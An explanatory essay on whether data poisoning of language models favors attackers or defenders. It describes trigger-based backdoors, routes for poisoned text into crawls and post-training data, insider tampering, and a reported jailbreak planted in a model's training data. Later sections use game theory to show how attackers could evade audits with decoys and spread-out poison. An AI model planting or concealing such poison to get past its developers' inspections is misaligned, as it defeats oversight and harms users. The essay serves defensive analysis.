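# Is training data poisoning offense-dominant or defense-dominant?

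## Data poisoning and the claim that it favors the defender

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training data so that the finished model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The technique is older than chatbots. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace its use against deep neural networks to an image-recognition experiment in which researchers added digital stickers to training pictures of stop signs to teach the model to misclassify them. Language models give attackers more opportunity because developers train them on text from much of the public web, where anyone can publish.

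Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models on ordinary text mixed with a few hundred poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with normal prose, followed by a rare marker, called a trigger, and then a run of random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic's October 2025 post about the joint study. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then they produced harmless gibberish. Behavior that a trigger switches on is called a backdoor.

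In the same post, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". Many people who write about security would call it offense-favored. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a model is made and who can access its data at each stage.

### How developers train a language model, and where poison gets in

Training starts with a crawl, in which automated programs copy pages from public websites. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, and some run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists text from the company's crawler alongside public and private datasets and synthetic data (text that other models generated). Crawling can go on for years, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it ran from March 2024 to July 2026 for Claude Opus 5.

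Developers then filter the data. The technical report *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a fairly typical sequence. The developers took Common Crawl data up to October 2025, removed menus and other page boilerplate, blocked web domains known to be malicious, kept only English and Chinese pages and removed near-duplicates. They then had language models score every document on qualities such as factual accuracy, coherence and safety. The model was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens from all sources, far more than any staff could read.

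In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in this corpus. It picks up grammar, facts and habits of style, and it picks up a link between a marker and gibberish by the same process. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning to reward preferred outputs. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

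An outsider can get poisoned text into pretraining data through web crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work: a web page must accept the attacker's text, the crawler's extracted output must contain it, and the developer's filters must let it through. Site owners control the first condition, and crawl operators and developers control the other two. The attacker controls none of them but can improve the odds by publishing in many places. Such an attack has apparently worked at least once outside a laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recounts how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

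Post-training is harder for outsiders to poison because, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes, attacks there assume access that ordinary web users lack. Data suppliers have that access. Developers often collect instruction examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting these contributions. The workforce can be very large. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, according to a company risk report summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic thought a threat actor could probably have found work at one of those vendors before April 2026. Anthropic was worried about biological weapons,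 but a poisoner could apply for the same jobs. How often anyone has tried is unknown, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning through the web.

An insider, either an employee or an intruder with an employee's credentials, can add documents after the filters have run. An insider may also tamper with the training procedure instead of the data, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. Inspecting the corpus would not reveal this tampering.

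### What the attacker is after

Older work on poisoning was mostly about classifiers, and the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) sorted attacks on them into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. For language models, it is more useful to sort attacks by whether they are meant to degrade the model, shift its opinions or plant a backdoor.

A degraded model performs its tasks worse, for instance by producing gibberish on many kinds of prompts. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy to detect, since capability benchmarks and performance monitoring measure the capabilities the attacker has damaged.

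A subtler kind of attack shifts the model's opinions so that it favors a product, a narrative or a government whenever the subject comes up. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard evaluations catch it fairly readily. That seems right for a heavy slant on topics that evaluators think to test, but it is less clear for a bias such as preferring one car maker over another, one of the biases that Graf and colleagues planted in their experiments.

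A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Souly and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a high success rate with the trigger and unchanged behavior without it, and they point out that ordinary evaluations can miss such a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also consider a more ambitious variant, a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that the models they knew lacked the situational awareness and agency for this, but that models might soon acquire both.

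The categories overlap. The gibberish trigger works as a backdoor, yet Graf and colleagues count nonsense on chosen phrases as a way of degrading a model, since it denies users an answer on those subjects. The distinction Fendley and colleagues draw between the stealth of the poisoned data and the stealth of the poisoned model matters more to the defender. The gibberish documents look bizarre to anyone who opens one, but the model they produce looks normal. When an attacker plants an opinion, each document reads like any other opinion on the internet, and the bias shows up when someone asks the model the right question. A developer who inspects only the data, or only the model, will therefore catch some kinds of attack and miss nearly all of others.

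### What "favors the defender" could mean

A contest is offense-dominant when, with both sides playing well, the attacker needs fewer resources to succeed than the defender needs to prevent that success, and defense-dominant when the reverse is true. People who argue about dominance tend to have one of three different quantities in mind, which can lead to different conclusions.

Some people use "favors" to describe which side wins when both have realistic budgets and use their best available strategies. The test is whether the released model still produces gibberish when the marker appears in its input.

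Others mean how much extra effort the defender needs to offset extra effort by the attacker. Suppose the attacker spends an afternoon inventing a second trigger. If the developer's filter already catches any document that turns into random tokens, the second trigger requires no extra work from the developer. If the developer has to hunt for each trigger separately, an afternoon of attack may require weeks of defense. A rich developer could still stop every attack in that case, but would spend more than the attacker each time.

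The remaining measure is the harm done before a defense works. A developer might find a backdoor with certainty and remove it cheaply, but only six months after release. The defender would then have won on outcome and marginal cost, but people who relied on the model during those six months would judge the result differently because they had been exposed to the backdoor.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues mainly that attackers can often cause downstream effects cheaply, while defenders pay heavily for detection, verification and restoration. Hershkovitz also stresses dormant poisoning, a manipulation that lies inactive until a crisis or a particular circumstance triggers it. That argument concerns harm done before the poisoning is discovered. Neither argument establishes which side would win if both played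 as well as possible, so Anthropic's claim could also be true.

### The claim and the order of moves

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker chooses the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the model trained on it. Anthropic gives this reason in a single sentence, and Souly and colleagues give the same reason in their paper's ethics statement, as part of the case for publishing. The argument rests on the order in which the attacker and defender act, and the paper's experiments do not test it. They measured how much poisoned data an attack needs when there is no defender.

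The intuition that data poisoning favors the defender is still a good one, because the poisoner has to act first and without full information. The developer then has several chances to respond. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups these by timing: removing suspicious samples before training, limiting their influence during training, or looking for backdoors and suppressing them afterwards.

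Attacks on a finished model's inputs happen in the opposite order, because the developer has already fixed the model and its safeguards when the attacker begins. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while it works for somebody else. The attacker can try many versions and keep whatever works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a test in which an automated attacker was allowed 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model used extended thinking and had no extra safeguards, only 0.31% of attempts succeeded, or about 25 in 8,000, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios.

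A poisoner can't make anything like 200 quick attempts, because each real test of a poisoned document means waiting for a developer to crawl it, train on it and release the model. The two kinds of attack do differ, then, but whether the difference favors the defender depends on five further premises, none of which Anthropic states in that sentence.

The claim that data poisoning favors the defender assumes that the attacker can't change the poison once the developer starts looking for it. This mostly holds within a single training run, because the attacker can edit the web page but not the copy already in the developer's corpus. It holds much less well across training runs. When the collection period is longer than two years, as for Claude Opus 5, an attacker can study one released model and publish new documents in time for the next. The assumption may not hold at all for an insider, who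 can watch the inspection and adjust the poison in response.

The developer must also inspect the data for poison. All large developers filter their training data, but filtering for quality is different from looking for poison. Graf and colleagues observe that the usual quality classifiers score whole documents, often by their likeness to Wikipedia or their educational value, and were not designed to detect adversarial text. These classifiers may happen to remove gibberish, but they have no criterion that would exclude a well-written lie. Developers also have little time to inspect the newest data. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and its system card is dated September 1, so the company had the newest documents for perhaps three months before release.

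The defender benefits from inspecting a model only if inspection can reveal poisoning, and Anthropic's own statements are in tension here. Writing about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as NDTV (2026) reported. That is compatible with the claim that poisoning favors the defender, since moving second can be an advantage in principle but worth little in practice if the defender cannot detect much. The strength of the claim therefore depends far more on the quality of the detection tools than on the order of moves.

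A developer who finds poisoning must also be able to fix it. Deleting poisoned documents before training taklittle effort. Deleting them after training does not change the model, and Graf and colleagues note that a remedy may require retraining from scratch. Souly and colleagues found, however, that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Attempts to exclude data from training can also fail. According to The Next Web, a Claude model that Anthropic asked to review its risk report criticized the company's reliance on a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly.

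Lastly, the attacker must not have foreseen the inspection. A defender who always inspects data the same way loses most of the benefit of moving second, because the attacker can prepare for that inspection in advance. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it, and developers who publish their data pipelines make this easier. Fendley and colleagues add that many studies of data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which allows the attacker to rehearse the whole attack on their own machines.

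## Why the order of moves matters: poisoning as a Stackelberg game

The Stackelberg game is game theorists' standard model for contests in which one side must commit before the other. One player, the leader, makes a choice, and the other, the follower, sees it before responding. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a market in which one of two firms fixes its output first. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes how to solve such a game backwards, starting with the follower's best reply to each action the leader could take. The leader then picks the action that gives it the best outcome given the follower's reply, and that action and reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and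 colleagues, 2020) follows the usual convention that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers.

The leader may commit to a single action (a pure strategy) or to a random draw among actions with stated probabilities (a mixed strategy). *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small game that shows how much a leader can gain by committing. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

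| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose simultaneously, the leader plays a, which gives the leader more than b whatever the follower does. The follower can foresee this and plays c, so each gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A leader who can commit to b in advance gets 2, because the follower's best reply to b is d. Committing to a fair coin toss between a and b raises the leader's average to 2.5, because the follower then expects 0.5 from either reply and, by the convention, picks d.

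Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in games like this, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that this is mainly because the leader can always commit to whatever they would have played anyway.

That seems to contradict Anthropic's argument, in which the poisoner is at a disadvantage because it moves first. Both can be right, because a leader who commits to probabilities reveals much less than one whose actual move the follower can see.

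### Airport patrols: the defender leads

Researchers who study physical security usually make the defender the leader. In Korzhyk and colleagues' security game, an attacker picks one of several targets and the defender has too few guards to cover them all. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which gives each target some probability of having a guard. The attacker learns those probabilities and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a program built on this model, to place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshals Service used a similar program to assign marshals to flights.

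The computer scientist Milind Tambe, a coauthor of that paper, did much of this work and wrote a 2011 book on the subject. The programs need a practical way to find the best probabilities. Birmpas and colleagues credit Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) with showing that this calculation is tractable when the leader knows both sides' payoffs.

Suppose an airport has two equally valuable terminals and one dog team. If the team always works at Terminal 1, an attacker avoids it by going to Terminal 2. If the police toss a coin every morning to choose the terminal, an attacker who has watched for a year knows that the odds are even but can't tell where the dogs will be tomorrow. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives this kind of repeated observation as the reason to model the defender as a leader with a mixed strategy.

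According to Pawlick and colleagues, models of computer security also often have the defender move first, because they assume that attackers study the defenses before attacking. This order suits prompt injection, where the attacker can probe a finished model, but it fits data poisoning less well.

### Poisoning: the attacker leads

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) recounts that some researchers modeled attacks on machine learning as games in which both sides choose simultaneously, while others used a leader and a follower. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried both orders of play and measured the difference. Their attacker adds poisoned images to a training set to make the classifier less accurate, and their defender trains the classifier on the mixture.

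The comparison used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. A convolutional network (a common design for image recognition) lost 1.11 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker led and 0.47 points when the defender led. Two simpler models also lost more accuracy when the attacker led (1.50 points against 1.06, and 2.79 against 2.56).

The attacker did more damage by going first, but this is weak evidence against the defender's advantage because the defender in this experiment made no use of moving second. It trained on every image it received, poisoned or clean, and the attacker could plan the poison around that. The attacker also had to design the poison for the defender's actual model. Poison that Lu and colleagues had designed against logistic regression, a much simpler model, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by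 only 0.27 points.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same game but allows the defender to inspect the data. A defender who detects the poison can avoid training on it, so the attacker has to choose poison that stays close to clean data or scores below the threshold of a detector the defender is likely to use. The paper is about an AI company that alters its model's published reasoning so that rivals learn less by training on it. The company moves first, and its rivals can then filter the text or change their training method. Hartman and colleagues therefore look for alterations that still work against the rival's best training method, and a poisoner who expects inspection has to reason in the same way.

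### What a visible first move costs

Let L(a, d) be the defender's loss when the attacker plants poison a and the defender responds with d. Assume for now that the attacker wants to maximize L and the defender wants to minimize it.

If the attacker moves first and the defender sees the poison, the defender picks whichever d gives the smallest loss against it. The attacker, knowing this, picks the a for which that smallest loss is largest. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defense, the maximum and the minimum swap places. The two results always stand in the same relation:

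max over a of [min over d of L(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of L(a, d)]

For any poison a′ and any defense d′, the smallest loss the defender could achieve against a′ is at most L(a′, d′), which is at most the largest loss the attacker could cause against d′. Since this holds for every pair, it also holds for the attacker's best a′ and the defender's best d′. The defender therefore never does worse by moving second, provided they can see what the attacker did.

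The order of moves can determine the developer's entire loss. Suppose an attacker poisons one of two datasets and the developer has time to check only one, losing 1 if they miss the poison and 0 if they find it. The developer loses 0 if they can see where the poison went before choosing, but 1 if they announce their choice first, because the attacker can then poison the other dataset.

The difference disappears when both sides can randomize and neither sees the outcome of the other's draw. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which dataset to check, the average loss is 0.5 wherever the attacker puts the poison. If the attacker tosses a coin to decide which dataset to poison, the average loss is 0.5 whichever one the developer checks. Announcing the coin toss beforehand doesn't change this, because the opponent learns only the odds.

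By the minimax theorem, the same is true of every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). One side has a mix of actions that guarantees it at least a certain average gain, and the other has a mix that limits the gain to that same amount, even if the opponent knows the mix. Korzhyk and colleagues note that committing to a mixed strategy therefore gives the same result as moving simultaneously in such games.

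In a strictly opposed contest, then, a leader gains nothing by committing to odds and can lose a great deal by committing to an action the follower sees. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that followers in practice see an action more often than a mixed strategy, and poisoning is a clear case. Police can keep the result of their coin toss secret until the morning of the patrol, but an attacker who chooses a website at random still leaves the actual poison in the corpus for the developer to find, which is what gives the developer the follower's advantage.

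Developers rarely see the poison perfectly. Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie (2022), in *2 × 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations*, studied followers who know the probability of each of the leader's actions and also get a noisy observation of the action taken. They proved that, when each side has two actions, the follower's payoff lies between what they would get with no observation and what they would get with a perfect one. In one of their examples, the follower expects −0.22 with no observation, about 1.51 with an observation that is right nine times in ten, and 2 with a perfect one. The extra information can't hurt in larger zero-sum games either, because the follower can ignore it.

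A glimpse of the leader's action is sometimes worthless to the follower. Sun and colleagues also give an example in which one action is best for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower can predict it and gains nothing from seeing it. An attacker with only one practical way into a corpus is in a similar position, and the developer should guard that route with or without a warning.

### When a leader can still gain

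Real attackers and developers don't want exactly opposite things. Developers dislike paying for audits and throwing away good data, while attackers dislike wasted effort. Korzhyk and colleagues make the same point about deployed security games, where an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, neither of which matters much to the defender. When some outcomes are better for both sides, a leader can commit to a strategy that steers the follower toward one of them.

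Suppose the developer loses 1 by running an audit, which always finds poison, and loses 10 if poison goes unaudited. The attacker gains 1 from undetected poison, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 by staying away. If both sides choose simultaneously, the attacker can't always stay away, because the developer would then stop auditing and the attacker would come back. In equilibrium, the developer audits half the time, the attacker plants poison a tenth of the time, and the developer's expected loss is 1.

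Now suppose the developer makes a binding public promise to audit half the time, or very slightly more. The attacker no longer expects to gain anything and stays away. The developer's expected loss falls to about 0.5, all of it from the audits themselves. The promise helps because it stops the developer from cutting back on audits when nothing seems to be happening.

Attackers can also gain from moving first, which explains the MNIST result. The defender minimized errors on the training data, including the poison, while the attacker tried to cause errors on new images. Those goals differ enough for the attacker to exploit the defender's training. When Lu and colleagues had the attacker try to raise the same error the defender was lowering, the attack almost stopped working. Logistic regression lost 0.02 points of accuracy, and the convolutional network gained 0.42.

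This fits the theory but doesn't test it cleanly, because the attacker's new goal was also a poor one. Poison that raises errors on the training data doesn't necessarily cause mistakes on new images.

### Ten sources and three audits

A slightly larger example distinguishes how much the developer gains by hiding its own move from how much it gains by seeing the attacker's. Suppose an attacker has poisoned one of ten data sources, all equally useful for the attack. The developer can audit only three of them, and an audit always detects any poison present.

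| What the developer does | Chance of catching the poison |
|---|---|
| Audits a fixed list of three sources, published in advance | 0% |
| Audits three sources at random | 30% |
| Follows a warning signal that is right half the time | 61% |
| Sees which source the attacker used | 100% |

If the developer publishes the list of sources it will audit, it catches nothing, because the attacker poisons one of the other seven. Random audits catch the poison 30% of the time, even if the attacker knows how the developer draws the sources. Being unpredictable therefore raises the detection rate from zero to 30%, and seeing the attacker's move before choosing what to audit would raise it to 100%.

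The warning signal could be something like a sudden burst of similar new pages. Say it points to one source and is right with probability q. The developer audits that source and two of the other nine at random. If the signal is wrong, the poison is in one of those nine, and the two random audits find it with probability 2/9. The overall chance of catching it is

q + (1 − q) × 2/9

At q = 0.1 the signal is no better than picking a source at random, and the developer catches the poison 30% of the time, the same as with random audits. The catch rate rises to 61% at q = 0.5 and 92% at q = 0.9. Each extra ten points of accuracy adds nearly eight points to the catch rate, so even a mediocre detector is well worth having. Even a signal that always flags the wrong source would help a developer who knew it was always wrong, because they could skip the flagged source and audit three of the other nine,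 for a catch rate of 33%.

A developer holds the whole corpus and so has, in one sense, already seen the attacker's move, but it gains no advantage from a poisoned page that nobody identifies. The value of q measures how well the developer has located the poison in that corpus.

The developer also has to recognize poison when auditing it. If audits miss it half the time, every figure in the table halves. A signal that is right half the time then gives a catch rate of 31%, about the same as random audits that never miss.

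The attacker can also spread the poison over several sources. If two of the ten sources are poisoned, a developer who audits three at random finds at least one poisoned source 53% of the time, but finds both only 7% of the time. Which probability matters depends on how much the developer learns from one discovery. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used all had the same trigger, so anyone who found one could search for the rest. Spreading such documents over more sources makes that first discovery more likely. If the attacker writes every document differently, and the poison in either source is enough to plant the backdoor, the developer has to find both sources.

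Choosing an audit policy is also harder when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on how guards can be scheduled, the defender's best commitment against an attacker who can strike only one target is also a sound strategy if that attacker hasn't been watching. The defender then doesn't need to know how much the attacker has observed. When the attacker could strike several targets, the best commitment was no longer sound against an attacker who hadn't been watching in a relatively large number of the games they tested.

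### When the follower's view is unreliable

In the ten-source example, the value of seeing the first move falls gradually as the signal gets worse. But Bagwell (1995), in the economics paper *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the first move can eliminate the leader's advantage.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this with a game based on two competing firms. The leader earns 4.80 if they commit to high output and the follower backs down, but only 3.20 in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will choose high output, and gets a signal about the leader's output that is right 99% of the time. If the signal indicates low output, the follower dismisses it as an error. A leader who knows this can cut output without provoking a response and earn 6.40,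 so the follower's certainty was mistaken and the commitment is not credible. If the players can use only pure strategies, the only equilibrium is the one in which the leader earns 3.20.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on that restriction to pure strategies. If the leader occasionally chooses low output, the follower has a reason to respond to the signal. The game then has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the original Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

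Huck and Müller's experiment supported them. Economics students played the game for five rounds, with 20 leaders at each level of noise. When signals were right 99% of the time, 13 leaders chose high output in the first round and 19 in the last. When signals were right 90% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise discouraged the students at first, but most learned that commitment was still an advantage.

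Bagwell's result is about a leader losing an advantage, so it doesn't directly apply to the developer's advantage as a follower. The result also depends on the follower being certain in advance what the leader will do. An attacker choosing among ten similar sources has good reason to be unpredictable, so the developer has no grounds to dismiss a warning.

The result matters more for a developer who tries to deter attacks by promising audits. The developer moves first, and outsiders can see very little of whether the audits happen. If an attacker were certain of the audits, they would ignore faint signs that the audits had lapsed, and the developer could save money by letting them lapse. An attacker who foresaw this would never be certain of the audits. If van Damme and Hurkens are right about how people play, a promise that outsiders can check fairly well keeps most of its deterrent value.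 However, the students had feedback after every round, while a poisoner may wait a year or more to learn what a developer did.

The cost of observing the leader's action can matter as much as noise in the observation. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games, if observation has even a small cost, the payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe the action at all. A follower who is confident about what the leader did won't pay to check. The equivalent risk in poisoning is that a developer who feels sure nobody has tampered with the data will stop paying to inspect it. Uncertainty about where poison might be gives a developer a reason to inspect only if they think the data may be poisoned.

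### The full sequence has four moves

So far the attacker has moved first and the developer second. In practice the developer has usually settled how to inspect data before the attacker publishes anything, and a backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the trigger. A fuller sequence looks like this:

1. The developer adopts an inspection policy, which determines the filters, the audits and the tests on the finished model.
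2. The attacker plants the poison, knowing as much of that policy as they have managed to learn.
3. The developer inspects the data and the trained model, and decides what to delete, whether to retrain and whether to release.
4. The attacker supplies the trigger to the released model.

The developer is the leader at the first move, so an attacker who learns the inspection policy can plan around it. How much this hurts the developer depends on how well the policy responds to what the attacker does. A policy of auditing three named sources is useless once it is public. If the developer could always audit whichever source contained the poison, publishing that policy would do no harm, because the attacker would have no safe source to move to. In terms of the loss function, a developer who can commit to the best reply to every possible a still gets the follower's result, max over a of min over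 d, even after announcing the policy first. Real detectors detect some kinds of poison and miss others, and secrecy and random audits are most valuable for the kinds they miss.

A poisoner may also mislead a developer who is choosing a policy. A developer that studies past attacks to decide where to look is a leader trying to learn the follower's preferences. Birmpas and colleagues showed that a follower can exploit this by consistently acting as if it had different preferences, so that the leader makes a commitment that suits the follower's real ones. For example, a poisoner might plant crude, conspicuous material in code repositories for a year so that the developer moves its auditors there, and then poison a discussion forum. The result assumes that the follower controls everything the leader learns about its preferences. A developer can protect itself by running its own trial attacks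 and keeping some audits random.

The developer's position is strongest at the third move. The poison is now fixed, and the developer can examine both the data and the model without revealing what it is looking for. It can also re-examine the same data later with better tools, which was a problem for people who had poisoned their own photographs to confuse face-recognition software.

The attacker makes the fourth move. The model is now fixed, and the attacker can choose when to use the trigger and against whom. If the model is publicly available, they can also check whether the backdoor survived by typing in the trigger. The developer can monitor what users send to the model, but usually doesn't know what the trigger is. An attack that shifts the model's opinions doesn't involve this move.

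The trigger is another obstacle for the attacker, because a backdoor attack requires access to the model's input as well as its training data, as Lu and colleagues point out. In the ten-source example, a developer with a half-reliable signal fails to stop the poison 39% of the time. If the attacker then has an even chance of getting the trigger in front of the model, the attack succeeds about 19% of the time. An attacker who wants to misuse a public chatbot can type in the trigger themselves, but one targeting a company's internal assistant has to get the trigger into something the assistant will read.

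## Defending after the fact: what happened to poisoned photographs

Face recognition provides the clearest test of what a developer can do by going back over old data. Around 2020, companies were copying photos from the web to train face recognition systems, and some of the people pictured tried to spoil the training data. A free program called Fawkes makes barely noticeable changes to a photo before its owner posts it. Users downloaded it more than 500,000 times between July 2020 and April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, appeared as a web application in January 2021.

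A model trained on the altered photos should learn to recognize the person by features that the tool added and the real face lacks. When a stalker or a security camera later takes an ordinary picture of that person, the model should fail to identify them. The attack needs no trigger, and it is meant to make the model worse at recognizing only that person.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two photo-altering tools, Fawkes and LowKey, and argued that no such tool could protect people for long. They treat the user who alters photos as the attacker and the company that trains the model as the defender, even though the company is invading people's privacy.

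### Why an alteration has to defeat every later model

Earlier work had treated the contest as a static game. The user alters a set of photos and publishes them under their own name. The trainer collects the photos and trains a model on them, and the model then receives a new, unaltered photo of the user. The user wins if the model names the wrong person and the published photos still look close to the originals.

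Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replaced this with a game of many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, perhaps altered with a newer tool, and the trainer adds them to everything collected before. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change a photo that the trainer has already copied. Faces also change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize the same person at 30.

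Suppose that in round 5 the trainer discovers a training method that resists every alteration used up to round 3. The trainer can then build a model from the photos collected in those three rounds and ignore everything posted since, so even an excellent new tool won't help the user. To stay protected, the user needs each round's alterations to defeat the training methods of that round and every later one. After ten rounds there are 55 such pairings, and the trainer succeeds if the alterations fail in any one of them.

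This defense is retroactive, meaning the defender finds it after the poison is published and applies it to data already collected. It extends the follower's advantage in the Stackelberg game, because the follower can respond again whenever a better defense is found. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that the two sides would never settle into an arms race, because each new attack protects only new photos, while each new defense also works on old ones.

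### The experiment

The researchers used FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They put 70% of each person's pictures in the training set and kept the rest for testing. In each experiment, they treated one celebrity as the attacker and altered all of that person's training pictures. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities.

The trainer used a feature extractor, a network that turns each photo into a list of numbers so that photos of the same person get similar lists. To identify the person in a new photo, the system finds the stored photo with the most similar list and returns the name attached to it.

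The tools worked against a standard extractor called WebFace. The system misidentified their users in 55 to 77% of test photos, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their photos.

The trainer then adapted, which required no access to the code of Fawkes or LowKey. Since anyone could run the tools, the researchers put photos of 265 other people through them and trained the extractor to recognize each person in both the altered and the original versions. The error rate for people who used the tools fell to that of the average user.

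Having samples also made the alterations easy to detect. A detector trained on photos of 25 people and tested on photos of 20 others caught 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

A third kind of trainer knew nothing about the tools and switched to a different extractor. The table gives some of the error rates for people who had used a tool.

| Alteration | Extractor | Error |
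|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, which Fawkes 1.0 targets | 100% |
| Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| LowKey | CLIP, as OpenAI released it | 29% |
| LowKey | CLIP, adapted to faces | 16% |

Fawkes 1.0 also failed against the MagFace extractor, though LowKey worked against it. LowKey still doubled the error rate of the adapted version of CLIP, a general image model, which got about 8% of unaltered photos wrong. That is some protection, but it is not much use to someone who wants to stay anonymous.

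These results mostly show that alterations fail against models the attacks' designers didn't plan for. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present them as evidence that better models defeat older attacks, but MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey.

A side experiment with ordinary pictures better tests whether alterations keep working over time. The researchers altered pictures to fool four image classifiers from 2015, and the share of pictures with the right label among the classifiers' top five guesses fell from 93% to zero. On the same altered pictures, that share was 36% for another model from December 2015 and 86% for one from October 2020. The trend supports the argument, although progress was uneven and the experiment altered test pictures rather than training data.

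The 6% in the table is the most relevant figure for the order of moves. Fawkes 1.0 defeated Celeb1M completely when a user had altered every photo with it, but it gave almost no protection to a user who had altered half of their photos with the older version. The older alterations didn't affect Celeb1M, so the trainer could use those photos like unaltered ones, and the system needs only one good match. For the same reason, a single unaltered photo online was enough to break the protection. A trainer could even use only photos posted before the first of these tools existed.

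Companies might still hesitate to adopt a robust model that is slightly less accurate for everyone else. The researchers therefore ran the most accurate model first and used the robust one only when the first model's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos went through both models, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's.

The test was artificial in some ways. The photos came from a curated collection, and only one person attacked at a time, which may have made the trainer's job easier. Other choices favored the user. The photos were already cropped and aligned, so the alterations didn't have to survive processing the user couldn't foresee. The researchers also counted only the system's first guess, whereas police could work through a list of 50 candidates.

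### Glaze, Nightshade and the artists

The same contest resumed in 2023 with paintings. Image generators can learn to imitate a living artist from a handful of pictures, and a University of Chicago team that included developers of Fawkes released Glaze to prevent this. Glaze alters a picture so that a model learns a different style from the one people see. The team's second tool, Nightshade, is designed to corrupt the model itself by teaching it wrong associations. Artists had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

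*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. For each artist, the researchers trained one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then asked people which output was better and closer to the artist's style. They scored each tool by how often people chose the output of the generator trained on protected pictures, so 50% would mean that the protection had no effect, and a score near zero that it worked perfectly. When the researchers cleaned the pictures with a standard image-enlarging model before training, the median score was above 40% for every tool. Glaze scored 30% even without any attempt to remove it, because the researchers' training script differed slightly from the one its developers had used.

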